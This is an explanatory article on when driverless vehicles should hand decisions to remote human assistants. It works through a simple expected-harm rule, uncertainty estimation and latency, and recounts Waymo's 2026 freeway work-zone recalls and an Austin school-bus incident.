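# Handing control from an automated vehicle to a remote human operator: when it helps and when it adds risk

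## What an unsure vehicle can do: continue, stop, ask or be driven remotely

When an automated vehicle with no driver on board meets a situation its software cannot resolve, a person in an operations centre, perhaps on another continent, can send it information over a data link or take over the steering and brakes. Driverless taxi companies use such staff every day, and AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, has published guidance on training them. A handover is the transfer of a decision, or of the driving itself, from the vehicle to a remote person. It can make a trip safer, but it can also add dangers that the vehicle would not have met by itself.

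A driverless taxi on a city street with one lane each way comes up behind a delivery lorry stopped in its lane, with the hazard lights on and nobody in the cab. The only way past is over the centre line. A human driver would wait for a gap and go round, judging almost without noticing that the lorry is parked and not queueing at a light, that the gap is long enough, and that nobody is about to step out from behind the tail lift. The taxi's software has to make the same judgements, and its confidence in one of them may be low. It can go round anyway, stop, stop and ask a remote person a question, or let a remote person drive it past.

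### Continuing and stopping

Most of the vocabulary for these choices comes from J3016, the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, according to which jobs a person does and which the system does. One job is the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. Another job is the fallback, which is the response when something has failed or when the vehicle is leaving the conditions it was designed for. At Level 3, the automated driving system (the hardware and software that do all of the driving) handles the driving task, but a person must be ready to perform the fallback. At Level 4, the system does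 both jobs, and nobody expects a person to step in.

These conditions are called the operational design domain. They can include roads, weather, time of day and speed; one of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Unlike a Level 5 system, a Level 4 system works only inside such a domain. The new edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published on 20 September 2026, sums up Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The definitions here are from the 2021 edition, which the research literature uses.

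A vehicle can be unsure what to do while still inside its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. For example, a parked lorry may make a taxi unsure even though the street is on its map and the weather is fine. A vehicle can also be outside its domain without being unsure.

If the taxi continues, it drives on without incident unless its software is wrong, in which case it is on the wrong side of the street with something coming towards it. Automated vehicles handle nearly everything without human help, and they have to, because a remote operator could not respond in time if a child ran into the road.

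Stopping is the cautious choice. J3016 calls the end state the minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. Researchers widely call the movement that brings the vehicle there the minimal risk manoeuvre, although the 2021 text has no entry for that phrase and uses the term "fallback". The vehicle can halt in its current path, or it can make a longer manoeuvre to clear the traffic lanes or even return to its depot. So a taxi on a hard shoulder and a taxi in the middle lane may both have reached a minimal risk condition, depending on what had failed and where.

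A taxi that waits behind the lorry for a gap has stopped for an obstacle and has not, strictly, entered a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for a vehicle slowing, pulling over and stopping whenever uncertainty arises. A cyclist stuck behind the taxi cannot see the difference, and the paper's main point holds under either definition. Stopping is meant to reduce the chance of a collision by reducing movement, which assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. That is already difficult on the lorry's street, where the stopped taxi adds a second obstacle and the next driver needs a longer gap to get past both.

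### Asking and being driven

SAE International defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice, by a person elsewhere, to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot manage. Two of its examples resemble the case of the lorry. In one, a remote assistant gives a vehicle a new path around unannounced roadworks that it cannot get past. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The automated driving system does all the driving in both examples. The taxi's assistant might confirm only that the lorry is parked, and the system would still find the gap, steer, and brake if a car appeared.

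The definition also gives the purpose of the advice, which is to let the trip continue. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, so in principle the vehicle prevents crashes itself and the remote assistant helps it resume after a stop. A rough way to judge any handover of this kind is to weigh the harm prevented by ending the stop against whatever goes wrong once the vehicle moves again on the assistant's advice.

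In remote driving, a person who is not at the vehicle's own controls performs some or all of the driving task in real time. The remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates, and has the authority to overrule the automated driving system. SAE International's wording also covers an owner who stands beside the car and parks it with a key fob, but the relevant cases here involve a person who is out of sight and works through a data link. Many writers call this teleoperation, a term SAE International avoids because the literature uses it inconsistently.

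The two forms can look alike from the operator's chair. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, therefore draw the line inside the vehicle. They divide the driving software into three stages: "sense" builds a picture of the surroundings and predicts how other road users will move, "plan" chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed, and "act" controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Input that the vehicle uses only at the sense or plan stage is remote assistance. Input that goes straight to the act stage is remote driving. Applied to the lorry, the test gives this:

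| What the remote person sends | Where the vehicle uses it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "The lorry is parked" | Sense | Remote assistance |
| "Go round it" | Plan (choice of manoeuvre) | Remote assistance |
| A path drawn around the lorry | Plan (path) | Remote assistance |
| Steering, throttle and brake commands | Act | Remote driving |

This test does not depend on what equipment the operator has. Shi and colleagues imagine an operator with a steering wheel and pedals who turns the wheel to show that the vehicle should go around an object. If the vehicle uses the movement as a hint about the scene and then plans its own path, that is still assistance. Some commands are harder to classify, such as a remote order to make a safe stop or to sound the horn. In 2025 Wolf and three co-authors proposed a separate category for these, called remote intervention. The 2026 paper, which Wolf also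 co-wrote, classifies at least one of them, switching off a defective vehicle, as assistance.

The test shows who is driving, but it shows less reliably who is preventing a collision. Shi and colleagues point out that an assistant who declares an area drivable may lead the system to disregard an object it had detected there. The vehicle is then outside its operational design domain and can no longer be relied on to avoid a crash, even though the person has only "assisted" it. They hold that the assistant must in that situation keep watching until the vehicle has passed through the area.

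### Watching

In remote monitoring, a person follows a vehicle's data and decides when to step in. While only monitoring, the person does not affect how the vehicle moves. Several surveys list monitoring as a third form of remote operation, alongside remote driving and remote assistance. Shi and colleagues object that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look out for, and they treat monitoring as part of the other two. A remote driver has to watch continuously, because watching is part of driving. A remote assistant may let the taxi pass the lorry and then turn to something else, provided the taxi stays within its domain.

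Who can start a handover matters for safety. An operator who is monitoring the vehicle can notice trouble that it has missed, but one who only answers requests cannot. J3016 draws a similar distinction for people inside the car, noting that someone who hears a telephone ring was not necessarily monitoring the telephone. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the American robotaxi company's account of its own practice, says that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles but respond to specific requests from the automated driving system. Under this arrangement, getting help depends on the software's ability to detect when it is unsure.

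### The steps of a handover

Suppose the taxi asks about the lorry. The handover then runs through six steps.

1. **The system detects doubt.** Its software identifies objects, forecasts their movement and looks for a safe path, and it attaches measures of confidence to the results. The software can be confident and wrong, and then no request goes out.
2. **The vehicle slows or stops.** At Level 4 it does this without waiting for anybody. It may come to rest where standing still is dangerous, on a junction or in front of a fire station.
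3. **The request waits for a free person.** When many vehicles ask at once the queue grows, and each of them goes on blocking its piece of road.
4. **A person views the scene.** The vehicle compresses its camera and other sensor data for transmission, and the operator's workstation unpacks and displays them, sometimes with several camera views stitched together. The operator may miss something that the picture leaves out, or misread something that it shows.
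5. **An answer or a command travels back.** For remote assistance this can be a single click, or a few points that software joins into a path; for remote driving it is a continuous stream of steering and pedal inputs. The link may delay or drop the message, so that it reaches a street that has changed in the meantime.
6. **The vehicle checks the input and acts.** An automated driving system can verify an assistant's advice, replan or refuse, and Waymo states that its own system may reject what the assistant proposes. The check can let a wrong answer through, because it may rely on the same sensing that was in doubt at the start.

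The last step is different under remote driving because the remote driver is allowed to overrule the system, which leaves only the safeguards on the vehicle. Shi and colleagues mention a controller that blocks steering inputs likely to cause a collision, a speed limit that drops as objects get closer, and a safe stop if the connection fails. Once the taxi is past the lorry, the remote driver also has to hand control back to the automated driving system, which creates another moment when the person and the system could each act as if the other were driving. An operator who has been monitoring can skip the first three steps and start with the scene already on the screen.

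### Why a driver in the seat is a different case

Handing control to a person is an older idea than remote operation. A Level 3 car does this whenever it alerts the person behind the wheel to take over, but a remote operator isn't necessarily equivalent to a person in the car.

A remote operator is not in the car and gets only what the sensors capture and the screen displays. SAE International expects the human at Level 3 to react to an obvious fault even if the system raises no alert, such as a burst tyre, which a driver feels as the car pulls to one side. J3016 allows a driverless Level 3 vehicle to have a remote person as its fallback, but only if that person can notice evident failures as well as requests to intervene, which is hard for someone who cannot feel the road. A person in the car has usually also seen some of the street on the way in. A remote assistant might start with a picture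 of the back of a lorry, and has to build up situation awareness (a grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next) from there.

Waymo gives the median one-way delay over the data link between vehicle and assistant as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A quarter of a second hardly matters when the assistant is answering whether a lorry is parked, but it may matter a good deal when someone is remotely steering around the lorry as a cyclist approaches.

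A remote assistant can have more time to respond than the driver of a Level 3 car. The Level 3 car is typically moving when it alerts its driver to take over, and J3016 requires it to keep driving for only "several seconds" after the alert. If an automated taxi has already stopped behind a lorry, the remote assistant has no such deadline and can check the scene again before responding, as long as the taxi is stopped somewhere safe.

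A driver in the seat also has only one car to think about. By the company's own figures, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. This level of staffing is workable because most vehicles need no help most of the time, but it depends on them not all becoming unsure at once.

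## Knowing when to ask: a decision rule and the California freeway incursions of 2026

An automated taxi that requested help whenever it was slightly uncertain would spend much of its day stopped in the road, and some of the answers it received would be wrong. But if it never requested help, it would sometimes drive into trouble that a person could have spotted at a glance. When it should request help depends on five quantities, the most important of which is the vehicle's own chance of being wrong.

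### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that continuing is a mistake, and H the harm that follows if it is. Any unit of harm will do, as long as injury, damage and obstruction are measured on the same scale. The expected harm of continuing is pH.

A vehicle that asks takes on two other risks. The remote person may give a wrong answer which the vehicle then follows. Call the chance of that q, and suppose for now that the harm is again H. Standing still also has a cost, because someone may run into the vehicle or swerve round it into somebody else. If that risk comes to c for each minute and the wait lasts T minutes, the expected harm of asking is qH + cT. Asking is the better choice when

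pH > qH + cT

or, after dividing both sides by H, when

p > q + cT/H.

The vehicle should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the remote person's by more than the harm from waiting divided by the harm from a wrong decision. The numbers in this table are invented. H is 1,000, p is 0.02 and q is 0.005 throughout, and only the wait and the vehicle's location change.

| Situation | Continuing (pH) | Wrong answers (qH) | Waiting (cT) | Asking in total |
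|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, half a minute (c = 2) | 20 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Quiet street, ten minutes (c = 2) | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Fast lane, half a minute (c = 50) | 20 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Asking is clearly better on the quiet street when the answer is prompt. Not asking becomes better when the wait there is ten minutes, or when the vehicle faces a short wait in a fast lane, although the vehicle and the remote person are as reliable as before. With these numbers, asking is better for waits of up to seven and a half minutes on the quiet street and 18 seconds in the fast lane. Both situations are plausible because waits lengthen when many vehicles ask at once, as they did in the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, and stopped vehicles have caused harm, as in the cases of Cruise in 2023 and Baidu in 2026.

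The rule compares only two options, and both are poor in the fast lane. A vehicle there may do better to move somewhere with a lower c before asking, or it could slow down to reduce H.

### What the rule leaves out

The value of q is the easiest to get wrong. An operator might measure it from a large sample of answers, most of them about easy matters such as an empty bag on the road. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that assistants answer 1,000 requests and get five wrong, so q is 0.005. If 950 of the requests were easy and produced one of the errors, the 50 hard requests produced the other four, and q for hard requests is 0.08. For a vehicle facing a hard case with p at 0.02, the expected loss would then be 80 from asking and 20 from continuing, even if the answer came at once.

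In practice p would rise on the hard cases too. The value of asking depends on whether the vehicle's error rate or the person's rises faster as scenes get harder. A person knows a lot about what roadworks and police officers mean, which favours asking. But whatever hid the danger from the vehicle's cameras may also hide it from the assistant.

H may also differ between the two sides. A taxi that misjudges the lorry while driving past at speed can do more damage than one that moves off from a standstill on bad advice and brakes a metre later. In such cases, the rule makes asking look worse than it is. The waiting term makes asking look better than it is, because c is unlikely to stay constant. Traffic builds up behind a stopped car and may include an ambulance, so one long wait can do more harm than several short ones that add up to the same time.

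Each request also occupies an operator, which lengthens T for the next vehicle. The rule leaves out this effect because it assumes that only one vehicle is requesting help.

### An answer that arrives too late

The rule also assumes that a right answer stays right. That holds for whether the lorry is parked, but whether there is room to pass it can change a second later. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists eight questions that a vehicle might put to a remote operator, each with a safe answer that changes after a delay. For example, the safe answer to whether the vehicle can pass a parked lorry changes from "pass" to "hold".

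Their framework quantifies this for an action a, such as turning left, and a delay τ between the vehicle's question and the moment it carries out the answer. The delay includes the person's thinking time and transmission in both directions. The safety of the action, S(a, τ), is the probability that the space the vehicle occupies after the delay doesn't overlap with another road user's. The action counts as safe if S(a, τ) is greater than 1 − λ, where λ is a chosen limit on risk. In the rule above, q grows with T, so waiting harms the vehicle in two ways.

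To make the effect visible, the system predicts how other road users will move and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It divides the road into a grid and calculates, for each cell, the highest probability of a collision if the vehicle is there when the answer takes effect. The operator sees these probabilities as a coloured overlay on a view from above, with dangerous cells in red. As the delay grows, the red area spreads and the safe area shrinks or moves.

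Xie and colleagues tested the idea in the CARLA driving simulator on a merge into a lane with oncoming traffic, a right turn and a left turn. They reported 100 trials for each combination of manoeuvre, delay and method, with random starting positions and speeds. No people took part; a program acted as the operator and called off the manoeuvre whenever the predicted chance of a collision passed 0.3. The vehicle followed its planned path until the delayed decision reached it, then braked. In the baseline condition, the program judged the scene as it stood and ignored the delay.

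| Delay | Merge: baseline / LAVQA | Right turn: baseline / LAVQA | Left turn: baseline / LAVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100% / 16% | 80.8% / 9% | 49% / 12% |
| 300 ms | 100% / 37% | 82.8% / 34% | 46% / 16.3% |
| 400 ms | 100% / 66% | 97.3% / 72.8% | 53.8% / 37.1% |

These are shares of trials that ended in a collision. The left-turn baselines for 200 and 300 milliseconds follow the paper's text and ratios, because its table swaps them. Some percentages, such as 80.8, cannot come from exactly 100 trials, so the decimals deserve little weight.

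The paper's main claim, a reduction of almost nine times, comes from the right turn at 200 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds the benefit shrinks to between 1.3 and 1.5 times, and collisions are common even with the overlay. Yet 400 milliseconds is very short for a delay that is supposed to include a person reading a question and deciding. If the trend continued to the several seconds a real answer takes, an operator who judges gaps in moving traffic would be of little use, with or without the overlay. The simulation also assumes that the operator reads the overlay perfectly and always obeys it.

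The results are a reason to choose the question carefully. A stopped vehicle can ask what the lorry is doing, since the answer will probably still be true in a minute, and use its own sensors to judge the gap when it moves. Waymo's practice of sending advice that the automated driving system may reject fits this division of work. The LAVQA vehicle also checks an answer before acting. Its planner rejects commands that are out of date or physically impossible, but a physically possible turn can still lead into the path of another car.

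The framework sends a question when the vehicle enters an area of high uncertainty or detects a rising probability of collision. It therefore depends on the vehicle's own estimate of risk, which was flawed even in the simulator. During the left turn, the perceived risk repeatedly rose and fell, which Xie and colleagues link to a motion predictor that may not have handled such an abrupt manoeuvre well.

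### How a vehicle estimates its own chance of being wrong

A vehicle can only apply the rule to its estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance that continuing is wrong is 0.3, but the software estimates 0.001. With the earlier numbers for a quiet street, the vehicle compares an expected harm of 1 for continuing with 6 for asking, and drives on. The real expected harm is 300. The remote staff may be quick, accurate and idle, but they can't help because the vehicle doesn't ask them. The opposite mistake does less harm each time. A vehicle that estimates p at 0.05 when it is really 0.001 incurs a harm of 6 where continuing would have incurred 1. But this mistake can happen far more often, and the extra requests fill the queue.

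Engineers can improve the estimate in several ways. All of these methods work well on scenes that resemble the data used to develop them and worse on other scenes.

A neural network that classifies a lane as open or closed gives each answer a confidence score, which often looks like a probability but does not behave like one. The network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the lanes it calls open with 90 per cent confidence are open. A common check sorts predictions into bands of confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number chosen using data that was not used in training. This lowers an overconfident network's confidence without changing which answer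 it ranks first.

An average can hide the errors that matter. If a test covers 10,000 stretches of lane, ten of them closed, and a network classifies all ten as open with 99 per cent confidence, those errors lower its overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. The network may appear very well calibrated overall and still be wrong about every closed lane in the test.

A system can detect unfamiliar scenes by measuring how far they lie from those in its training data, for example by comparing the network's internal representation of a new scene with stored ones. Another method is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Either method can detect a fallen tree or an overturned trailer. Roadworks are harder because a coned-off lane consists of familiar objects, such as cones, lane markings, lorries and flashing lights. A system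 may recognise every object without recognising that the lane is closed. Networks trained on the same data may also make the same mistake, in which case they won't disagree.

**Conformal prediction** replaces a single answer with a set of answers, with a guarantee of how often the set includes the true one. Engineers take a batch of scenes with known answers, say 999, and score how badly the system's prediction fitted the true answer in each. For a target of 95 per cent, they sort the scores and note the 950th smallest. On a new scene, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than that score. The vehicle continues if only "open" remains, but has a reason to ask if both "open" and "closed" remain.

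The true answer will be in the set at least 95 per cent of the time, provided that the new scene comes from the same mix as the batch. This holds however poor the underlying network is, although a poor network produces larger sets and more requests. But the 95 per cent is an average over all scenes, so a system that is right about every ordinary lane can meet the target while being wrong about every closed one, as long as closed lanes are rare. Engineers can run the procedure separately for closed lanes if they have enough examples of them. The guarantee also stops applying when the roadworks change, because new scenes no longer come from the same mix as the batch.

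**Predicting failure.** A second model can be trained on past mistakes, such as crashes, near misses and test-driver takeovers, to estimate from the current scene whether the driving system is about to make another. It can flag conditions in which the system tends to fail, even when the system's confidence is high. However, training requires recorded failures, and companies have the fewest examples of the rarest and worst kinds.

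Whichever method a company uses, it must set a threshold above which the vehicle asks for help. A miss is when the vehicle should have asked but didn't, and a false alarm is a request it didn't need to make. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, which soon outnumber necessary requests because real trouble is rare.

In another invented example, continuing would be wrong in 100 of 100,000 encounters. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and raises a false alarm in only 2 per cent of the others makes 90 useful requests and 1,998 useless ones, and misses ten. About 96 per cent of the requests to remote staff are then unnecessary. A company that finds this intolerable will raise the threshold and accept more than ten misses. Staff who have seen twenty harmless requests in a row may also approve the next one too readily, which raises q.

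### Thirteen entries in the spring of 2026

Misses have occurred in Waymo's freeway service. Its robotaxis began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway work zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the vehicles' response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. A company committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

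These dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". It said the system had failed to recognise the work zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

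Under the decision rule, the two causes are different failures. A system that doesn't recognise the work zone estimates p as close to zero, so it doesn't request help. One that detects the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else may have a fair estimate of p but the wrong weights, so that it treats entering the closed lane as the lesser harm. Better calibration would help with the first failure but do little for the second. Waymo didn't state how many of the thirteen entries had each cause.

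A passenger's account suggests that at least one vehicle showed little hesitation. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée in May, told reporters that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. One frightened passenger's account is weak evidence of what the software was computing, but a vehicle that had detected high uncertainty and was searching for a place to stop would be unlikely to accelerate.

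A second Waymo recall from the same spring involved a different failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, the company described vehicles on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, and slowed without stopping. A lower threshold for stopping might have fixed this because the system had detected the danger, but no threshold helps a vehicle that misclassifies a closed lane as open.

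When five or seven cars from one fleet make the same kind of mistake in one day, the errors are related because the cars run the same software, whereas the errors of seven human drivers would be mostly independent. This is bad for safety, but it also means that after the first car enters a closure, the company has strong evidence about what the next car will do there, whatever that car's own confidence. A person who learned of the first entry could route the other cars away without waiting for any of them to request help.

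### The remedy, and the return of the problem

In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and unspecified "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July described new software that would recognise freeway work zones better, rank them higher relative to other hazards, and slow the vehicle when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is sensible when p is uncertain because it reduces the harm of a mistake. Waymo also reported that it had changed its operations to identify planned work zones in advance and to allow "more Remote Assistance capability" if a vehicle entered one.

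That last measure applies after a car has mistakenly entered a closure. A remote assistant might help the car find its way out from among the cones, which is useful when workers are on foot nearby, but the dangerous moment of entry has already passed. The measure also seems to work only if the car or somebody else detects that the car is in a closure. The measures for planned closures may do more good. All six Phoenix entries were into closures that road authorities had planned, so a company with the right schedule could have kept its cars out even if none of them recognised a sign.

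Waymo said that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and that all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, which may refer to when passengers could again book freeway trips.

The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the company's later recall documents, eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven. Two of the November incidents drew the state's attention. On the 5th, three vehicles drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a vehicle on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding traffic back.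 The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave these dates to the Associated Press (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Unless one of the dates is wrong, there were two separate groups of three, on the 5th and the 9th.

The I-280 case involved a traffic break rather than a coned-off lane. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly across all the lanes so that the road ahead empties, for instance to let a crew clear debris. Most human drivers understand a row of police cars with traffic bunched behind it to mean "stay back". The Waymo tried to overtake, and Rivers says it went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage in which an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

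Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a weaker source than the news agencies, adds that several officers had to use their cars to block the vehicle, and that the Highway Patrol had no communication with the company about the incident. If that is right, the officers, who best understood the situation, could not reach anyone who could instruct the car. Waymo's assistants wait for the vehicle to request help, so they are not involved when its software has high confidence in its driving and officers cannot phone the company.

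Meanwhile, Waymo had narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive on 6 November, to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), three more vehicles drove through a coned-off section. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on the recall filing, reports further limits on 10 and 11 November. A vehicle whose operational design domain excludes closed lanes must still recognise them to stay inside that domain, unless someone has given it their locations.

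### The restriction of 11 November

The California DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, effective 11 November, and announced the decision on 17 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told reporters that the service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. He also told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed incidents on 18 May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

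To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The conditions reported by CBS News concern what the vehicle can do by itself and do not include remote assistance. That emphasis seems right for this kind of failure, since vehicles that detected no problem would not have sent any more requests to a larger remote staff.

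On 19 November Waymo filed two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One, numbered 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, and its cars are staying off freeways for now. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision in May. According to Tiền Phong, the Waymo vehicle recognised an officer's signal to stop and halted, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the Waymo vehicle set off without a signal to do so and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

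That collision is a small, clear case of a vehicle underestimating its uncertainty. It first made the right decision, but when the officer disappeared from view, it treated the absence of a visible signal as permission to proceed. Its estimate of p should have risen at that point, and an assistant looking at the previous ten seconds of video could have told it to stay where it was.

### Did the vehicles ask for help?

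Waymo has not disclosed in either version of the June recall report whether the vehicles asked for remote help. The report contains no record of requests to remote assistants during the thirteen entries, no figures for how confident the software was, and no count of the closed lanes that the fleet handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can work out a miss rate. The November statements from the DMV and Waymo, as quoted in the press, do not address the question either. Some vehicles may have asked and got no answer in time, or an assistant may have answered wrongly. The stated cause, a failure to recognise the zone, makes it more likely that many never asked, but that is an inference.

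The remedy depends on whether the vehicles asked for help. If they never asked, the fault lies in the estimate of p, and the remedy is better detection or a prompt from outside. If they asked while travelling at speed, T is the problem. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, raised this second possibility in an interview for KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), saying that latency becomes a big issue for remote staff at 70 miles an hour. At that speed a car covers about eight metres during the 250-millisecond one-way delay to Waymo's assistants abroad, and more than 900 metres in the half-minute that a person might need to look and answer. To get an answer before it reaches the cones, a vehicle has to ask well in advance or slow down a great deal.

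The rule can still favour asking on a freeway, because an error there can also do more harm, with workers on foot and traffic at full speed. If H is 5,000 instead of 1,000 and the other invented numbers for the fast lane stay the same, the expected loss is 100 from continuing and 50 from asking. Even a half-minute stop in a live lane is then the better choice, and the vehicle should ask once p passes 1 per cent. That threshold is useful only if the system can distinguish a 1 per cent chance of error from a 0.1 per cent chance in a kind of scene it seldom meets. After the events of spring and autumn 2026, there is little reason to think that Waymo's system could do so with closed lanes.

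When a vehicle's estimate of p is that unreliable, the prompt to ask for help has to come from a road authority's schedule of closures, a report from the first car to go wrong, or a police officer who has a number to call. Failing those, the company or the regulator can keep the vehicle off the road in question, as both did in November.

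## A wrong answer from a remote assistant: the Austin school bus, January 2026

The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes may never have asked for help, but on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, asked a remote assistant a question and got a wrong answer. In the decision rule, q is the chance of a wrong answer, but the harm it does depends heavily on what the car would have done without it.

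### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend. The car starts the exchange. The assistant sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the feeds. In most exchanges, the car sends a question and the assistant answers it. At roadworks with an odd arrangement of cones, for instance, the question might be which lane the cones are meant to close.

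Assistants can also mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Waymo gives the example of a truck that needed to get past one of its cars on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars don't usually drive across private driveways, but an assistant's guidance helped the car make room.

By this account the car remains in control throughout. It keeps using its own sensors while it waits and after the answer arrives, and it may stop despite the advice. The rule that staff only advise has one exception. Some assistants in the United States can prompt a stationary car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, though Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that this had never happened outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

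In the same letter, quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that a car may ask for help in an ambiguous situation "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", and that exchanges "typically last only seconds". This matters for Austin because a request for help doesn't show how uncertain the software was. Its confidence may have been anywhere from very low to nearly certain.

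### East Oltorf Street

The sequence of events comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes each way with no divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The Waymo, with nobody inside, was coming the other way in the left through lane and was the first vehicle to stop.

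Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent its prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo set off past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and there was no crash.

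The traffic may have misled the assistant. Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the answer came, much as they would have if its signals had been off. This is a guess, because the NTSB has not published what the assistant saw, how long the assistant looked or whether anyone rewound the video. Bad visibility is not an obvious explanation, since it was daylight and the weather was clear. Senator Markey's office has asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. A split-second delay seems an unlikely cause, because the car had already stopped and the correct answer was still "yes" when it moved off.

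The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and it does not appear to have published further findings or any recommendations since March. When the NTSB opened the investigation in January, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that it would likely take 12 to 14 months. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected it to take 12 to 24. He points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that any recommendations will not be binding.

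### The recall a month earlier

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that went out widely in September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

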